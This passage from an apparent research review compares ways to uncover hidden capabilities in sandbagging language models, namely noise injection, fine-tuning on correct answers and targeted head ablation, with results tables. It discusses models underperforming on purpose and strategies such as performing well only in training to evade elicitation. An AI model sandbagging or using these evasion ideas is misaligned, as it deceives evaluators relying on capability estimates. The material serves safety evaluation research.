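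With noise, Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on reasoning problems and on difficult science questions. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. That difference is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.018), although some of it may reflect the lower starting scores of sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues typically saw ratios of about 2 in models that had been told to underperform, so success against instructed sandbagging is a poor guide to success against trained sandbagging.

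An average difference this small helps little in judging a single case. The ratios had spreads of 0.116 and 0.076, both larger than the gap between the averages. If the ratios followed bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the averages would flag about 60% of the sandbagging cases and 36% of the others. If models sandbagged on one task in 20, only about 8% of the flagged cases would actually be sandbagging.

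### What a higher score can mean

Noise raised Cedar's scores on some tasks even after the password had unlocked it. Models that nobody trained to hide anything also improve when researchers remove a few well-chosen heads, as an earlier section described. A test can fail to bring out everything a model can do because the model leans towards one answer, replies in the wrong format, or is affected by interference from another task. Disturbing the model can reduce this under-elicitation, just as it can break a password lock. A higher score under noise is therefore evidence that the first test underestimated the model, but not that the model was hiding anything.

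To show concealment, an auditor would need evidence that the model does worse because it is being tested. The auditor could ask equally hard questions with and without signs of an evaluation, and check whether the disturbance helps only when those signs are present. Tan and colleagues' models trained with reinforcement learning would show this difference, but Cedar would not, because it underperforms whenever the password is missing.

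A score that doesn't rise doesn't prove that the ability is absent, either. Niyigaba and colleagues added noise to two versions of the open model Mistral that had gone through circuit breaking, and the models scored 0.0% and 0.1% on multiple-choice questions. Scores that far below guessing probably mean that the models weren't giving usable answers. Yet one of them got 60.8% right when the researchers supplied the first words of its reply.

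### Training on correct answers

Brief training on correct answers has worked better. Greenblatt and colleagues tried it on password-locked models in four areas: programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and multiple-choice exams. Where answers were long, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice exams took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is only a letter. Training on one category of mathematics problems also restored performance on the others, and could unlock abilities locked with a different password.

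The method depends on good examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than that model but often well below their own hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without examples, rewarding the model's own correct answers. This recovered most of the programming ability, but it worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated one so weak that there were few correct solutions to reward.

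Training can also teach a model new skills, in which case a higher score doesn't show what the model could do before. This clearly happened in the auditing games, where most of the models won or drew nearly every game of tic-tac-toe after training on one winning game. Their opponent always played the same way, so they only had to repeat the moves they had seen. Oak is a less obvious case. Training on one example raised its score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. The other 22 points can't have come from undoing the lock, so they must reflect new skill or ordinary under-elicitation that the password didn't fix.

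Training is more likely to have revealed an ability, rather than taught it, if the examples don't contain what the model needs for the test. A single programming solution can't teach a model to program. When the blue team trained Cedar on one science question, its tic-tac-toe score rose by 41 points. Such transfer is good evidence that the ability was already there, but not that the model was hiding it, since the honest 8-billion-parameter Llama also gained 10 points on reasoning problems from a single programming example.

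The evidence is most convincing when the training answers are bad. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on more answers from the weak model they already imitated, and accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Later experiments got much larger gains by training for many passes over a handful of poor answers, sometimes only two. Poor answers can't teach a model to give good ones, so the training must have disturbed the lock, much as noise is supposed to.

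The distinction gets harder to draw with more training data, as it does for masks trained on right answers. The best control is to give the same training to a similar model that never had the ability. For example, the models trained on filtered data in the previous section were slow to learn the missing material. But slow learning doesn't prove that a model lacked the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch with a lock already in place, and these needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks that had acquired the lock later.

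Models that sandbag for reasons of their own could be harder to unlock than any of these. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model might perform well only when it detects that it is in training, and keep underperforming elsewhere. It might also avoid good answers so consistently that reinforcement learning has none to reward. Password-locked models have no such strategy, so success with them may overstate how well training would work on models that do.

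### How noise and training compare

The most direct comparison so far is by Niyigaba and colleagues (November 2026). The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, for models told to underperform. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small addition to the weights.

| Model | Sandbagging | Noise | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Training selected heads | Five examples in the prompt |
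|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% | 64.9% | 68.1% | 71.4% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 70.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% | 60.1% | 62.4% | 63.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% | 74.5% | – | 76.8% | 20.0% |

Full fine-tuning beat noise in every comparison, including on two other sets of questions. LoRA did about as well as noise in Qwen3 and much better in the other models. Fine-tuning was less reliable than its averages suggest, since the result of full fine-tuning for Qwen3 varied by 19 points between trials.

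The column for selected heads uses a more targeted disturbance. In an honest model, the outputs of certain groups of heads rise and fall together from question to question. Niyigaba and colleagues found that these correlations weaken during sandbagging, and they selected the heads whose correlations weakened most. Zeroing those heads recovered more accuracy than the average random set of the same size in all 16 comparisons, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. Beating the average is a modest standard, because some of the random sets may have done better. For the table, they then trained replacement outputs for the selected heads on correct answers, so those scores may partly reflect new learning.

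The ranking changes with the kind of lock. On two password-locked versions of Mistral, noise reached only about 16%, and full fine-tuning reached 28.2% and 17.8%. Training selected heads reached 52.3% and 51.6%, but putting five worked examples in the prompt did about as well or better, at 57.8% and 51.4%. Fine-tuning may have done worse here than in the auditing games because a multiple-choice answer gives the model less to learn from than a full worked solution.

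No method works best in every case, so evaluators should try several and treat the highest score as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, after ruling out that the method taught the model the capability. The evidence for brief training on correct answers is much stronger than the evidence for noise. Adding noise requires no examples, but calculating the improvement ratio requires knowing which answers are right, so anyone who can run a noise test on multiple-choice questions already has the material for training. Noise is more useful on tasks where a program can check for success but nobody has a good solution to show the model, although reinforcement learning is also an option there. For open-ended work such as research, evaluators may have neither good examples nor a reliable way to score the results, and none of these experiments tested that case.
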